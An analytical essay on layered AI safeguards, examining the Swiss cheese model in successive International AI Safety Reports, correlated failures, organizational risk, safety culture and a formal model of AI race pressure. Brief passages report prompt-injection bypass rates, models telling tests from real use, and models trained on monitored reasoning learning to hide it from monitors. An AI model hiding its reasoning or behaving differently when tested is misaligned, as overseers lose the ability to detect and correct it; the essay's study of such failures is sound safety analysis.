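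*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses the Swiss cheese model to describe four layers of safeguards. Training interventions, such as RLHF, limit what a model will do. Deployment interventions, such as filters, make harmful outputs harder to obtain. Monitoring after deployment, with tools such as watermarks, helps detect misuse. The fourth layer, societal resilience, is society's ability to resist, recover from or adapt to harm. The paper claims only that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed.

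In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) printed the picture again and resumed using the word "independent". The word appears in a table that repeats the January 2025 definition, in the text beside the picture and in the glossary, but not in the executive summary's explanation of the strategy.

| Edition | Layers or examples | "Independent" in the description |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Unnamed mitigation measures | Not in the chapter's key points |
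| January 2025 | Vaccines, masks and hand washing, as a comparison | Yes |
| November 2025 | Training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, societal resilience | No |
| February 2026 | Technical, organizational and societal measures | Yes, in three places |

In the editions that use the word, "independent" is a design requirement for the layers, and none of these passages cites a test of whether current safeguards meet it. In the caption to the 2026 picture, Bengio and colleagues nevertheless write that layering today's flawed techniques "can offer much stronger protection". The claim is defensible, since even correlated layers help, but how much stronger the protection is depends on how independent the layers are.

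"Independent" also has a weaker meaning. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which draws on reactor safety, describes "independent and redundant layers of defense" that compensate for human and mechanical failures. An engineer may call two layers independent because neither needs the other to work. A spare pump with its own power supply is independent of the main pump in this sense, but both can still fail together if the same overworked crew maintains them. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities requires statistical independence, which is much harder to achieve.

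The comparison with infectious disease, which the 2026 edition repeats, illustrates the difference. A mask works whether or not its wearer is vaccinated. But someone who distrusts the health authorities may refuse both, so unvaccinated people may be less likely than average to wear masks. Distrust is then a common cause of both refusals, and masks and vaccines together protect people less than their separate success rates suggest.

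Bengio and colleagues do discuss shared weaknesses elsewhere in the 2026 edition. They write that a fault in a model that powers many applications can spread to all of them, and that even "ostensibly independent models may share vulnerabilities" because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Their discussion concerns hospitals, banks and other users that depend on a few models, and they do not apply the point to models that filter or monitor other models.

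One group of measures in the 2026 edition is more plausibly independent. Bengio and colleagues include controls outside the AI system in defence in depth, such as restrictions on the reagents needed for a biological attack. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also screen orders for dangerous sequences. A rushed release at an AI developer does not make a DNA supplier's screening worse. But both measures protect only against biological attacks and would not stop an AI system from breaking into a computer network.

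### What a 50% success rate says about the layers

In the November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers can bypass safeguards about half of the time when they have ten attempts. The data come from developers' reports on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. Each point on the update's chart is the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts against one model shortly after its release. This share fell slightly over time, but the chart ends with models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence of how strong current safeguards are.

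The figure in the update counts attacks that succeeded, but someone reading quickly can mistake it for how many layers fail. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* states at one point that an adversary can break through "about half of protections" with repeated attempts, although it later gives the figure correctly. The difference matters because a stack still stops the attack if half of its layers hold.

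The chance of success on a single attempt is lower than 50% if attackers gain anything from repetition. If every attempt had the same probability *p* of success and the attempts were independent, then

$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.5$$

which gives a *p* of about 6.7%. Real attackers learn from their failures, and some targets are easier than others. Without the assumption of independence, the average success rate per attempt could lie anywhere between 5% and 50%.

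None of this shows whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a system has two layers and 6.7% of attempts get past both. The layers could be independent and each fail about 26% of the time, or they could each fail only 6.7% of the time but always on the same attempts. Adding a third layer like the others would lower the chance that an attacker succeeds within ten attempts from 50% to about 16% in the first case, but would leave it at 50% in the second. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to run the same attacks against each layer separately and record which attacks pass which layers.

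More relevantly, the update finds that attacks designed to break each layer can defeat several of them. Such attacks do not require the layers to share a weakness, since a patient attacker can find a different flaw in each one and combine them.

### Organizational measures as a layer and as the core

The text beside the 2026 picture lists organizational measures among the layers, alongside technical and societal ones, so how a company runs itself is one layer among others. But Bengio and colleagues also put "risk governance" at the centre of a diagram of risk management. By this they mean the processes that connect a company's decisions about risk to its strategy and settle who is responsible for what. They call governance the core because it helps the company identify, analyse and reduce risks.

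The two treatments are hard to reconcile. If governance is the core, poor governance weakens the search for risks, the tests and the safeguards at the same time, so it is a common cause, like safety culture in Reason's account. Bengio and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and in the same section they define defence in depth by its independent layers.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report puts less emphasis on leadership than the January 2025 edition. In 2025, Bengio wrote that risk management practices "require commitment from organisational leadership and aligned organisational incentives". The corresponding passage in 2026 calls leadership commitment and incentives "often relevant" to how policies work in practice. This may be only because the later edition describes practices without recommending them. Both passages also mention internal review panels, oversight committees and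 ethics boards, but neither describes a case in which weak leadership left a hole in a particular safeguard.

Other parts of the two editions describe methods a company could use to find such cases. The January 2025 edition describes system safety engineering, which starts from the idea that accidents can have more complex causes than a failed component or a chain of events. It also mentions the practice in other industries of separating the people who own a risk from those who oversee them and those who audit both. The 2026 edition lists system safety analysis in a table of 14 methods for analysing risk, and includes human factors and process failures in that entry. But Bengio and colleagues observe that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited.

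### Competition, incentives and particular layers

In the 2024 interim edition, Bengio calls competition a "risk factor", meaning a condition that makes risks more likely or more harmful, rather than a risk itself. A state-of-the-art model costs a great deal to develop but little to distribute to additional users, so the first company to build the most capable model may capture much of the market. Companies therefore have strong incentives to build quickly and weak incentives to invest in safety. Competition resembles a common cause because it raises several risks at once, but it acts on the risks directly, and Bengio does not say which safeguards it weakens.

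The International AI Safety Report 2026 moves competition to a section on market failures. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and may lose market share to less cautious rivals. They add that much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company, which reduces its incentive to prevent it, and that countries face a similar choice between speed and safety. They present these points before discussing layered safeguards, as one of ten challenges that make AI risks hard to manage. In the terms of this reference report's second question, competition is mostly background.

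Three other passages do link incentives to a weaker or missing layer. One, in the November 2025 update, concerns removing harmful knowledge from training data. Bengio and colleagues note that limiting a model's capabilities can conflict with commercial objectives, since the coding skill that customers pay for is also useful for cyberattacks. This is a safety tax on the safeguard, although they do not report that any company has avoided using the safeguard for that reason.

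The 2026 edition's discussion of people's growing reliance on AI links incentives to deploy quickly with fewer opportunities to study the effects and put safeguards in place. The passage does not name the safeguards, and it attributes the incentives to organizations and governments in general.

The most developed link between incentives and a weakened layer concerns societal resilience, the last of the update's four layers. Resilience benefits everyone a little, so each company or government has reason to leave the spending to others. AI developers also bear only part of the harm their systems cause. Bengio and colleagues connect these incentives with a funding gap, comparing private investment in generative AI, which was $33.9 billion in 2024, with resilience programmes such as the UK AI Security Institute's grants of up to £4 million in total. The size of the gap is uncertain because the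 OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes resilience, and the share that will go to resilience is unknown.

Each of the three passages is about a single kind of protection, and none suggests that the same pressure could weaken several layers of one company's system at once.

### Decisions that affect several safeguards at once

The series nevertheless contains material for such an argument. At least 12 companies have published what the reports call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they plan to test and control their most capable models. Many of these plans rely on "if-then" commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will strengthen security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

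This arrangement makes several safeguards depend on one test. If the test misses the dangerous capability, the company may leave off all the extra protections, however well each would have worked. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that delaying a release for more testing can put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Race pressure could therefore produce aligned holes if a company shortens its tests, fails to detect that a model has crossed a threshold, and so does not strengthen security, deployment controls or monitoring.

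This sequence is an inference, and the behaviour of some companies in 2025 counts against it. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied stronger protections to new models as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. A company that treats an uncertain result as a positive one is much less likely to miss a threshold, but it could still miss one if a shortened test gives a clear but wrong result.

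Training can also damage a safeguard that the company plans to use later. Some AI systems write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of harmful plans. If developers also use what they find there to train the model, it may learn to hide suspicious reasoning while still producing the unwanted outputs, and the monitor would then miss the problem. Bengio and colleagues take this result from experiments, so it is better supported than the argument about missed thresholds. Deciding to train on the monitored text therefore creates a latent condition.

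Several safeguards also depend on the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a model does. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's output filters, monitoring or account bans, and can train away some of its refusals. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on tracing the origin of content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. Bengio and colleagues report this pattern but not the study's explanation for it, which would matter because production pressure and technical difficulty call for different remedies.

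They also say that voluntary plans have an advantage, because companies can adapt them quickly as the technology changes. This flexibility is also a weakness, because it lets a manager under pressure change the plans. The 2026 edition notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because the frameworks are recent and companies publish little information about compliance.

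### What the company plans cover

Bengio and colleagues summarize the frameworks of 12 companies, using the versions available by the end of 2025. Most cover biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Several also cover AI that automates AI research, manipulates people or escapes human control. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "critical" level in one of these areas, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until its safeguards meet the standard for that level.

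No entry includes a failure of the company's own management among the covered risks. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem, because the lists classify kinds of harm and a latent condition is a cause of harm. A company might address its own weaknesses elsewhere in the document. In the summary, managers appear as people who approve safeguards. At NVIDIA, a model with the second-highest risk score needs the approval of a business unit leader, and one with the highest score needs the approval of an independent committee. However, a business unit leader also has products to deliver and may be under more production pressure than anyone else in the process.

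In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind address the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. They concentrate on technical approaches to two of the areas of risk they identify, misuse by people and misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human intentions. To prevent misuse, they would identify dangerous capabilities early and then rely on security, access restrictions, monitoring and changes to the model itself. The last four measures are layers in the sense of the Swiss cheese picture. Several of them depend on the initial search for dangerous capabilities, as the if-then commitments do.

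### For and against a technical scope

It is reasonable to leave management out of a plan of this kind, because the people who design filters and training methods usually have no authority over release dates, budgets or competition between companies. They can do useful work on the problems they understand and leave the rest to economists, lawyers and specialists in organizations. Even a well-managed company would also need filters and training methods that work.

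Technical claims are also easier to test than organizational ones. Researchers can run ten thousand attacks against a filter and publish the failure rate, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment. Measuring how much a tight schedule weakened the same filter is much harder, because nobody can repeat the company's development work under a different schedule. If a plan mixed the two kinds of claim, readers might trust the organizational claims more than they should because the technical ones are better supported.

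A narrow scope can also make responsibility clearer. A research team that promises a working monitor can be judged on whether it delivers one. If the plan also covered culture, competition and international politics, the team could blame almost any failure on something outside its control. Reason's own worry about investigations that moved too far from the accident supports this argument.

In the 2024 interim edition, Bengio excluded political, legal and social measures from the chapter on mitigation but called them "equally important", and added that nobody puts technical solutions into practice in a vacuum. The 2026 edition ended this exclusion by replacing the chapter on "technical approaches" from the first two editions with one on "risk management", which has sections on institutional challenges and company practices.

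If technical and organizational measures are as intertwined as Bengio says, a failure rate measured in a laboratory holds only while the company maintains the safeguard under similar conditions. A filter that stops 95% of attacks in March may stop fewer in September, after the team that updated it has moved to another product. If a safety plan leaves out staffing, readers who see only the 95% may conclude that staffing does not matter, even if the company did not intend this. Governments, customers and journalists want to know whether a system is safe, and they may read a list of safeguards as the answer.

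A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular setting. It therefore has to show that the safeguards are sufficient, which a research agenda does not have to do. Shah and colleagues outline how the elements of their approach could combine into safety cases, and these would depend on organizational conditions. For example, an argument that monitoring makes a model safe depends on the assumption that someone reads the alerts, has the authority to shut the model down, and will use that authority even on the day before a launch.

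Companies could keep the technical scope of their research and still address this by writing such assumptions into the safety case, with evidence for each. For monitoring, the evidence might include how many staff are on duty, how quickly they answered past alerts and whether managers ever overruled them. Current practice falls short of this. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organizations that reported on their risk management, which found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. They also cite research that found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation.

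## Organizational risk in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks"

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposes that companies should have to show that their plans are safe before they begin to train a system. This would include showing that their procedures for future decisions are sound. The three authors, all at the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper for a wide audience and published it in June 2023, five months before the Bletchley Park summit. Organizational risk has its own chapter, alongside chapters on malicious use, the AI race and rogue AIs, meaning systems that pursue goals against human interests.

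Hendrycks and Mazeika, who also co-wrote the overview, had addressed part of this subject a year earlier in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which tried to bring concepts from safety engineering to machine learning researchers. A few months before that, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had observed that work called AI safety mostly dealt with the internal parts of a system, such as its objective function, and that these alone cannot explain accidents.

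Both papers date from before or just after the release of GPT-4. Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (first published in 2025), repeats the 2023 chapter almost word for word and adds a long chapter on safety engineering.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents no matter how careful their operators are. These technologies are complex, with parts that interact in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure spreads quickly and leaves people little time to intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the complexity with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, where a maintenance tag covered a valve's position lights and the operators did not notice that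 the valve was closed. They discuss coupling only near the end of the chapter, where they recommend designing systems so that one malfunction is less likely to set off others.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to be harder to manage than a nuclear reactor. Engineers understand the physics of reactors and test the components to extremes, whereas nobody fully understands how a deep learning system works, and new abilities can appear during training without warning. Flaws can also stay hidden in systems that seem to have mastered a task. For example, researchers found a weakness in KataGo, a very strong Go program, that let human amateurs beat it consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that because organizations cannot prevent every accident, they should concentrate on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes.

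"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" draws on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous systems for long periods without disaster. The usual examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. Their staff study near misses, report their own mistakes, look for new ways the system could fail, and practise responding to surprises. The paper adds job rotation and leaving decisions to the operating staff who know most about the problem.

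Perrow's theory is in tension with this research because it attributes accidents to the structure of the technology, while the research finds the means of avoiding disaster in the organization. Hendrycks and colleagues can use both because they distinguish accidents from catastrophes. The distinction works well for a reactor whose containment building limits the damage from a meltdown. It works less well for a dangerous AI model that leaks, where the first accident may already be the catastrophe because, as they point out, anyone can copy the model and nobody can recall it.

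The evidence from high-reliability organizations is also weaker than it looks, because researchers picked organizations that had avoided disaster. Without a comparison group that had the same habits and failed anyway, we can't tell how much the habits contributed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite nuclear reactors both as a success of good organization and as a source of accidents. They do say that high-reliability practices are no panacea and that AI developers will have to go beyond them.

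"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" places most weight on safety culture. In a strong safety culture, people treat safety as a key objective instead of a constraint on their work, leaders are committed to it, and staff can raise problems without fear of retribution. The paper adds a questioning attitude and a security mindset. A questioning attitude means continually challenging current conditions to find discrepancies, and the paper suggests this might have prevented the explosion at Chernobyl. A security mindset means thinking like an attacker, planning for the worst case, and taking small errors seriously, because an adversary may exploit them or "correlated failures" may make them worse.

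One of the paper's examples connects such habits to a particular safeguard. Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, said that until 1977 the US Air Force set the codes that unlocked its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. If so, a decision by the people in charge had made the lock almost useless, which is a clear example of a latent condition. But the story is disputed, and the headline of the article that the paper cites for it is the Air Force's denial, according to the references in *Organizational Risks*, an online version of the chapter.

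### The reversed reward and safetywashing

The chapter's best example from AI is a bug at OpenAI, which Daniel Ziegler and colleagues described in 2019. Researchers were training a language model to write helpful, uplifting text. While cleaning up the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, the score that training teaches a model to maximize. The model learned to produce what it should have avoided, and it generated hate-filled and sexually explicit text overnight without anyone stopping it.

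In Reason's terms, reversing the sign was the active failure. The latent conditions were the lack of a check that would have caught the change before it reached a training run, and the lack of an effective way to halt the run as it continued overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues use the episode to argue that a similar bug in a more powerful system could be catastrophic. Although the example appears in a chapter on organizations, they mostly leave the organization out of it. They do not ask who had decided that runs could continue unattended, or whether anyone had considered an automatic stop.

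"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also discusses safetywashing, in which an organization exaggerates its commitment to safety or the effectiveness of its safety work. A company may advertise its dedication while very few of its researchers work on anything that makes its systems safer. It may also present a general improvement, such as better reasoning, as progress in making AI follow human values. Safetywashing produces layers of defense that exist mainly on paper, and an outsider who counts the safeguards in the company's publications will include them.

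The second kind of safetywashing is hard to identify because many methods improve both safety and capabilities. Training a model on users' preferences makes it less toxic, but users also prefer cleverer assistants, so the same training makes the model more capable and potentially more dangerous. Dung and Mai think this overlap is why companies willingly adopt RLHF. Hendrycks and colleagues see it as a reason to doubt that such training lowers the overall risk, and they want developers to measure both effects. They think most organizations rely on intuition and appeals to authority instead. They also suggest that at least 30% of a developer's research scientists should work on safety. An auditor could check this target, provided the company does not relabel other research as safety work to meet it.

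### Safety culture drawn as a slice

The chapter presents the Swiss cheese model as a principle of safe design. The layers it names are safety culture, red teaming (employing people to attack a system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security and transparency. According to the figure caption, the model shows "how technical factors can improve organizational safety". In Reason's account, the influence runs mainly the other way, from organizational decisions to the condition of the technical safeguards.

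The text next to the drawing is no clearer. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce the model as something to use in addition to human factors, but then list safety culture as one of its layers, having just called it one of the most important human factors.

A defensive layer stands between a hazard and harm. A filter blocks dangerous answers, for example, and access controls keep thieves from the model weights. Safety culture usually works indirectly, by affecting whether engineers keep the filter up to date, staff follow the access rules, and executives act on the red team's report.

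Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the five layers fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, so that all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. If the culture collapses and counts only as one layer, the company still has four working layers, which fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if the bad culture also triples the failure rate of those four layers, to 30% each, they fail together in 0.3⁴ of cases, or about 1 in 120, which is 81 times the 1 in 10,000 rate.

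The drawing can also lead managers to add red teaming when they need to fix a poor safety culture. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" states that the strengths of one layer make up for the weaknesses of another, which implies that more red teaming could compensate for the culture. But a red team can only find problems. If nobody at the company wants to hear about them, executives will ignore a larger team's findings too.

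Drawing culture as a slice is partly justified, because culture sometimes does work as a barrier, for instance when an engineer refuses to approve a release and the release stops. A drawing for a general audience also has to simplify, and many such drawings leave organizations out. Still, the drawing would have been more accurate if the slice had represented a specific organizational check, such as a review board with the power to halt a launch, and culture had been placed underneath all the slices, where Reason's fuller 1997 drawing has its organizational factors.

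The chapter also contains a short story that is much closer to Reason's account than the drawing is. A company hires a chief risk officer only to satisfy regulators. The officer warns that the safeguards against misuse are too weak for the upcoming model, but the other executives overrule the warning. One remarks that competitors do much less, and another expects research to improve the safeguards before the release. When a hacker later uses the model to try to break into a bank, the company blocks only that kind of help. The risk officer resigns, bound to silence by a non-disparagement agreement. A more agreeable successor approves the next model, which terrorists use to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

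In the story, the executives' complacency leaves a hole in a specific safeguard, and the agreement keeps the public from learning about it. This answers the third of the four questions, which is how an organizational factor leads to a hole. Because the story is fiction, it shows how "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" explains such failures but is not evidence of how often they happen.

### What the textbook assumes about each layer

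Hendrycks again draws safety culture as a layer in his textbook, and this time he puts a number on what layers contribute. He measures reliability in nines. A system that works with probability *p* has *k* nines, where

$$k=-\log_{10}(1-p)$$

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Hendrycks thinks it is often reasonable to assume that an additional layer of defense removes about 90% of the remaining risk, which adds one nine. His example has three layers: training that makes a model reject 90% of harmful requests, an "artificial conscience" that fails 10% of the time, and AI watchdogs that catch 90% of misbehaviour.

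Whether these add up to three nines depends on what the 90% refers to. The probability that three layers all fail is

$$P(F_1)\times P(F_2\mid F_1)\times P(F_3\mid F_1,F_2)$$

where *F₁* means that the first layer fails and the bar means "given that". To get three nines, the second layer must stop 90% of what gets past the first, and the third must stop 90% of what gets past both. The rates in the example describe each layer by itself. The two kinds of rate are equal if the layers are independent, but generally not otherwise.

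The hypothetical company from the discussion of Dung and Mai shows the difference. It has a 10% chance of being in a bad organizational condition, in which each layer fails 55% of the time instead of 5%. Each layer still fails 10% of the time on average. But the second layer fails in about 33% of the cases that get past the first, and the third fails in about 52% of the cases that get past both. The probability that all three fail together is about 0.017, or 1.8 nines.

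Hendrycks warns that layers can affect one another. In his example, a person who avoids other people to avoid infection may weaken their immune system. Here one layer damages another, whereas a common cause, such as a company-wide hiring freeze, would damage both at once. He also classes the Swiss cheese model as a "component failure" model and uses it as a starting point for students, before sections on the limitations of such models, systemic accident models and drift into failure.

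### Diffuse causes in the 2022 paper

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika had described organizational factors quite differently. They call safety an emergent property of a sociotechnical system, one that results from how people, rules and machines work together rather than from any single part. They write that hazards are "neither isolated nor independent", and they treat safety culture as a systemic factor, one of many that influence failures indirectly or diffusely.

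The other factors Hendrycks and Mazeika list are unusually specific. A safety team may lack staff, computing power or money for data. Leaders may be poorly informed or imprudent. A field may not reward people for improving safety. Safety features may cost so much that designers leave them out, a problem also called the safety tax. Hendrycks and Mazeika also list productivity pressures separately from competition pressures, and write that both can lead teams to cut corners or ignore troubling signs. This is the distinction between production pressure and race pressure, which the 2023 paper largely drops.

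"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also cites a 1984 report on aircraft for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding a safety feature late can be expensive or impossible, so developers may have to release the system without it. Although the estimate is old and concerns aircraft, the argument is very close to Reason's view that the people who operate a system inherit weaknesses from choices others made years before.

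Much of this comes from Leveson, and Hendrycks and Mazeika adapt her diagram of control between regulators, companies and operators. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) classes the Swiss cheese model as a linear model, one that treats accidents as chains of failures. The 2023 chapter includes a version of her diagram and, on the next page, a Swiss cheese diagram. The organization influences everything below it in the first diagram, while its culture is one safeguard in a series in the second, and the chapter does not explain how the two fit together.

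The 2022 account also has a weakness. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that researchers should not have to show a direct link between their work and a particular failure, because this requirement favours simple, linear stories and excludes remote causes. If they are right, requiring a path from each organizational factor to a hole looks too strict. Complex accidents do have many interacting causes, but an analyst can describe even a feedback loop step by step, so that somebody else can check each step. For example, a deadline may weaken a test, whose false reassurance then justifies an even shorter deadline. A factor that influences everything diffusely has no such steps to check.

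The paper's practical tool, a questionnaire for researchers about the effects of their own work, has the same problem. One question covers direct effects on hazards and another covers diffuse effects. The suggested answers to the second include safety culture, audits, productivity pressures, redundancy and defence in depth. This list mixes safeguards with the conditions that weaken them, and a researcher can name any item without saying how it affects another.

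### Challenger and the AI race

In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues classify organizational risk as an accidental cause of catastrophe and the AI race as an environmental or structural one. They support this division with disasters that, in their view, happened without much competition, above all the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In their chapter on the race, they cite other disasters, which they attribute to commercial rivalry.

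| Disaster | Chapter | What went wrong, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Pinto | AI race | A fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions, in a car that Ford planned to develop in 25 months |
| Two Boeing crashes, 346 deaths | AI race | Inadequate testing and pilot training |
| Bhopal | AI race | Neglected maintenance and staff training |
| Challenger | Organizational risk | The pace of launches overtook safety |
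| Chernobyl | Organizational risk | An inadequately prepared night shift mishandled a test |
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Organizational risk | A procedural failure and poor maintenance |

A reader could hardly guess the second column from the last. Poor maintenance and poor preparation of staff appear in both chapters, and Reason used Bhopal as one of his main cases of organizational failure. The chapters differ in whether the paper identifies a rival as part of the cause. Even that distinction is doubtful for Sverdlovsk, since a Soviet military laboratory that handled anthrax during the Cold War presumably existed because of competition between states.

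Challenger is the most important case because "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" returns to it twice. According to the paper, the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by 1986, and there was no urgent need to outperform rivals. Yet it also attributes the disaster to a launch culture in which keeping up the pace mattered more than safety, which is a form of production pressure.

The presidential commission under William Rogers, which reported in June 1986, described this pressure in detail. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. The commission found that the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launch vehicle had put the agency under relentless pressure to fly more often, and commitments to customers added to that pressure. NASA had postponed buying spare parts to fund other items in its budget, and had cut its safety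 and quality staff. Trying to fly more on limited resources was thus a common cause that weakened several protections together.

The commission also described how pressure affected the launch decision. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. Their managers first supported them, then reversed the recommendation at the urging of NASA, a major customer they wanted to accommodate. The commission found no evidence that outsiders had pressured the officials who approved the launch.

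Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right that a contest with the Soviet Union did not cause the accident, but "the absence of competitive pressure" is too strong. NASA was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to sell satellite launches, although it is hard to say how much this mattered on the night before the launch. More importantly, readers may take the phrase to mean that nobody was in a hurry. The paper's source for the launch culture is a 1996 book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, best known for the idea of normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal.

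The chapters are not completely separate. Near its end, the paper describes a hypothetical race that leads a company to spend less on information security. As a result, one of its AI systems leaks and reaches someone who wants to do harm. In this example, race pressure leads to a budget decision that opens a hole in a named layer of defense. Only one layer is involved, but the same budget cut could just as well reduce red teaming and anomaly detection.

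The paper's main point about organizational risk holds despite these objections. Even if a developer had no rivals, its staff would still make coding errors, its managers would still have budgets and deadlines, and its executives might still dismiss a warning because the last one had come to nothing. Competition can make all of this worse, and formal models of racing are meant to estimate by how much. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. But someone who thought only about the race could easily believe that a treaty or a monopoly would solve the problem.

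To reduce race pressure, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" suggests that countries might develop advanced AI together in a single public project, as European states did for particle physics at CERN. Such a project would have no rival of comparable size, but it would still have governments waiting for results, a budget to defend and a promised delivery date, much like NASA before the Challenger launch in 1986.

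## Race pressure: a formal model and Anthropic's changed pause commitment

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Competition is the only reason any team has to be careless, so the model shows what race pressure can do by itself, without bad management, tiredness or a tight budget. By contrast, a single public project would have deadlines and budgets but no rival.

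### Capability, safety and enmity

The model has *n* teams. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

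The maximum *µ* expresses how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that when *µ* is high, a team gives up only a small proportion of its score to reach a given level of safety. When *µ* is close to zero, skill hardly matters, and the teams end up taking no precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

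Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5 start at total safety, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01/*µ*, or 0.0067. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.0067. But its AI now fails 1% of the time in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The cut is worthwhile, and the other team reasons in the same way. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. At *s* = 0.75, the gain from a further cut of 0.01 is only 0.0067 × 0.75, or 0.005, which equals the loss, so both teams stop there.

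In general, when *µ* is less than *en*, the teams settle at

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

and otherwise they choose total safety. In the example, the probability of disaster is 25%. Neither team has gained from this. Each still wins half the time, and the value each can expect has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375.

Information makes the outcome worse. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams take large risks because they would seldom win otherwise. In the example, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2, and the risk of disaster rises to 50%. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it. In the example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the average risk across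 races is 52%.

The same formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for other cases with *µ* = 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and here five teams are always more dangerous than two. But Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

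The results on information are less reliable than the others. When two teams know only their own capability, the formula still gives a risk of about 15% at zero enmity, although teams that don't care who wins have no reason to cut safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that keeping capabilities secret can damage the trust teams need to reach agreements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists secrecy as a harm of racing because it hinders public debate about the risks.

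*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players who decide when to deploy. Unlike the teams in the previous model, these players are not restrained by fear of disaster. The catastrophe hurts both players whoever causes it, so its size cancels out when each compares moving now with waiting. Each still fears coming second, so they race however large the catastrophe is.

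### A single safety level

Armstrong and colleagues represent all of a team's precautions with a single number. A 25% risk of disaster could come from safeguards that fail independently or from safeguards that always fail together. Both cases are identical in the model, which includes race pressure but no separate layers of defense that the pressure could weaken.

The teams also know exactly how much each cut changes the probability of disaster. A manager who takes a week out of a testing schedule doesn't know this, and she may believe, perhaps correctly, that the risk hasn't changed.

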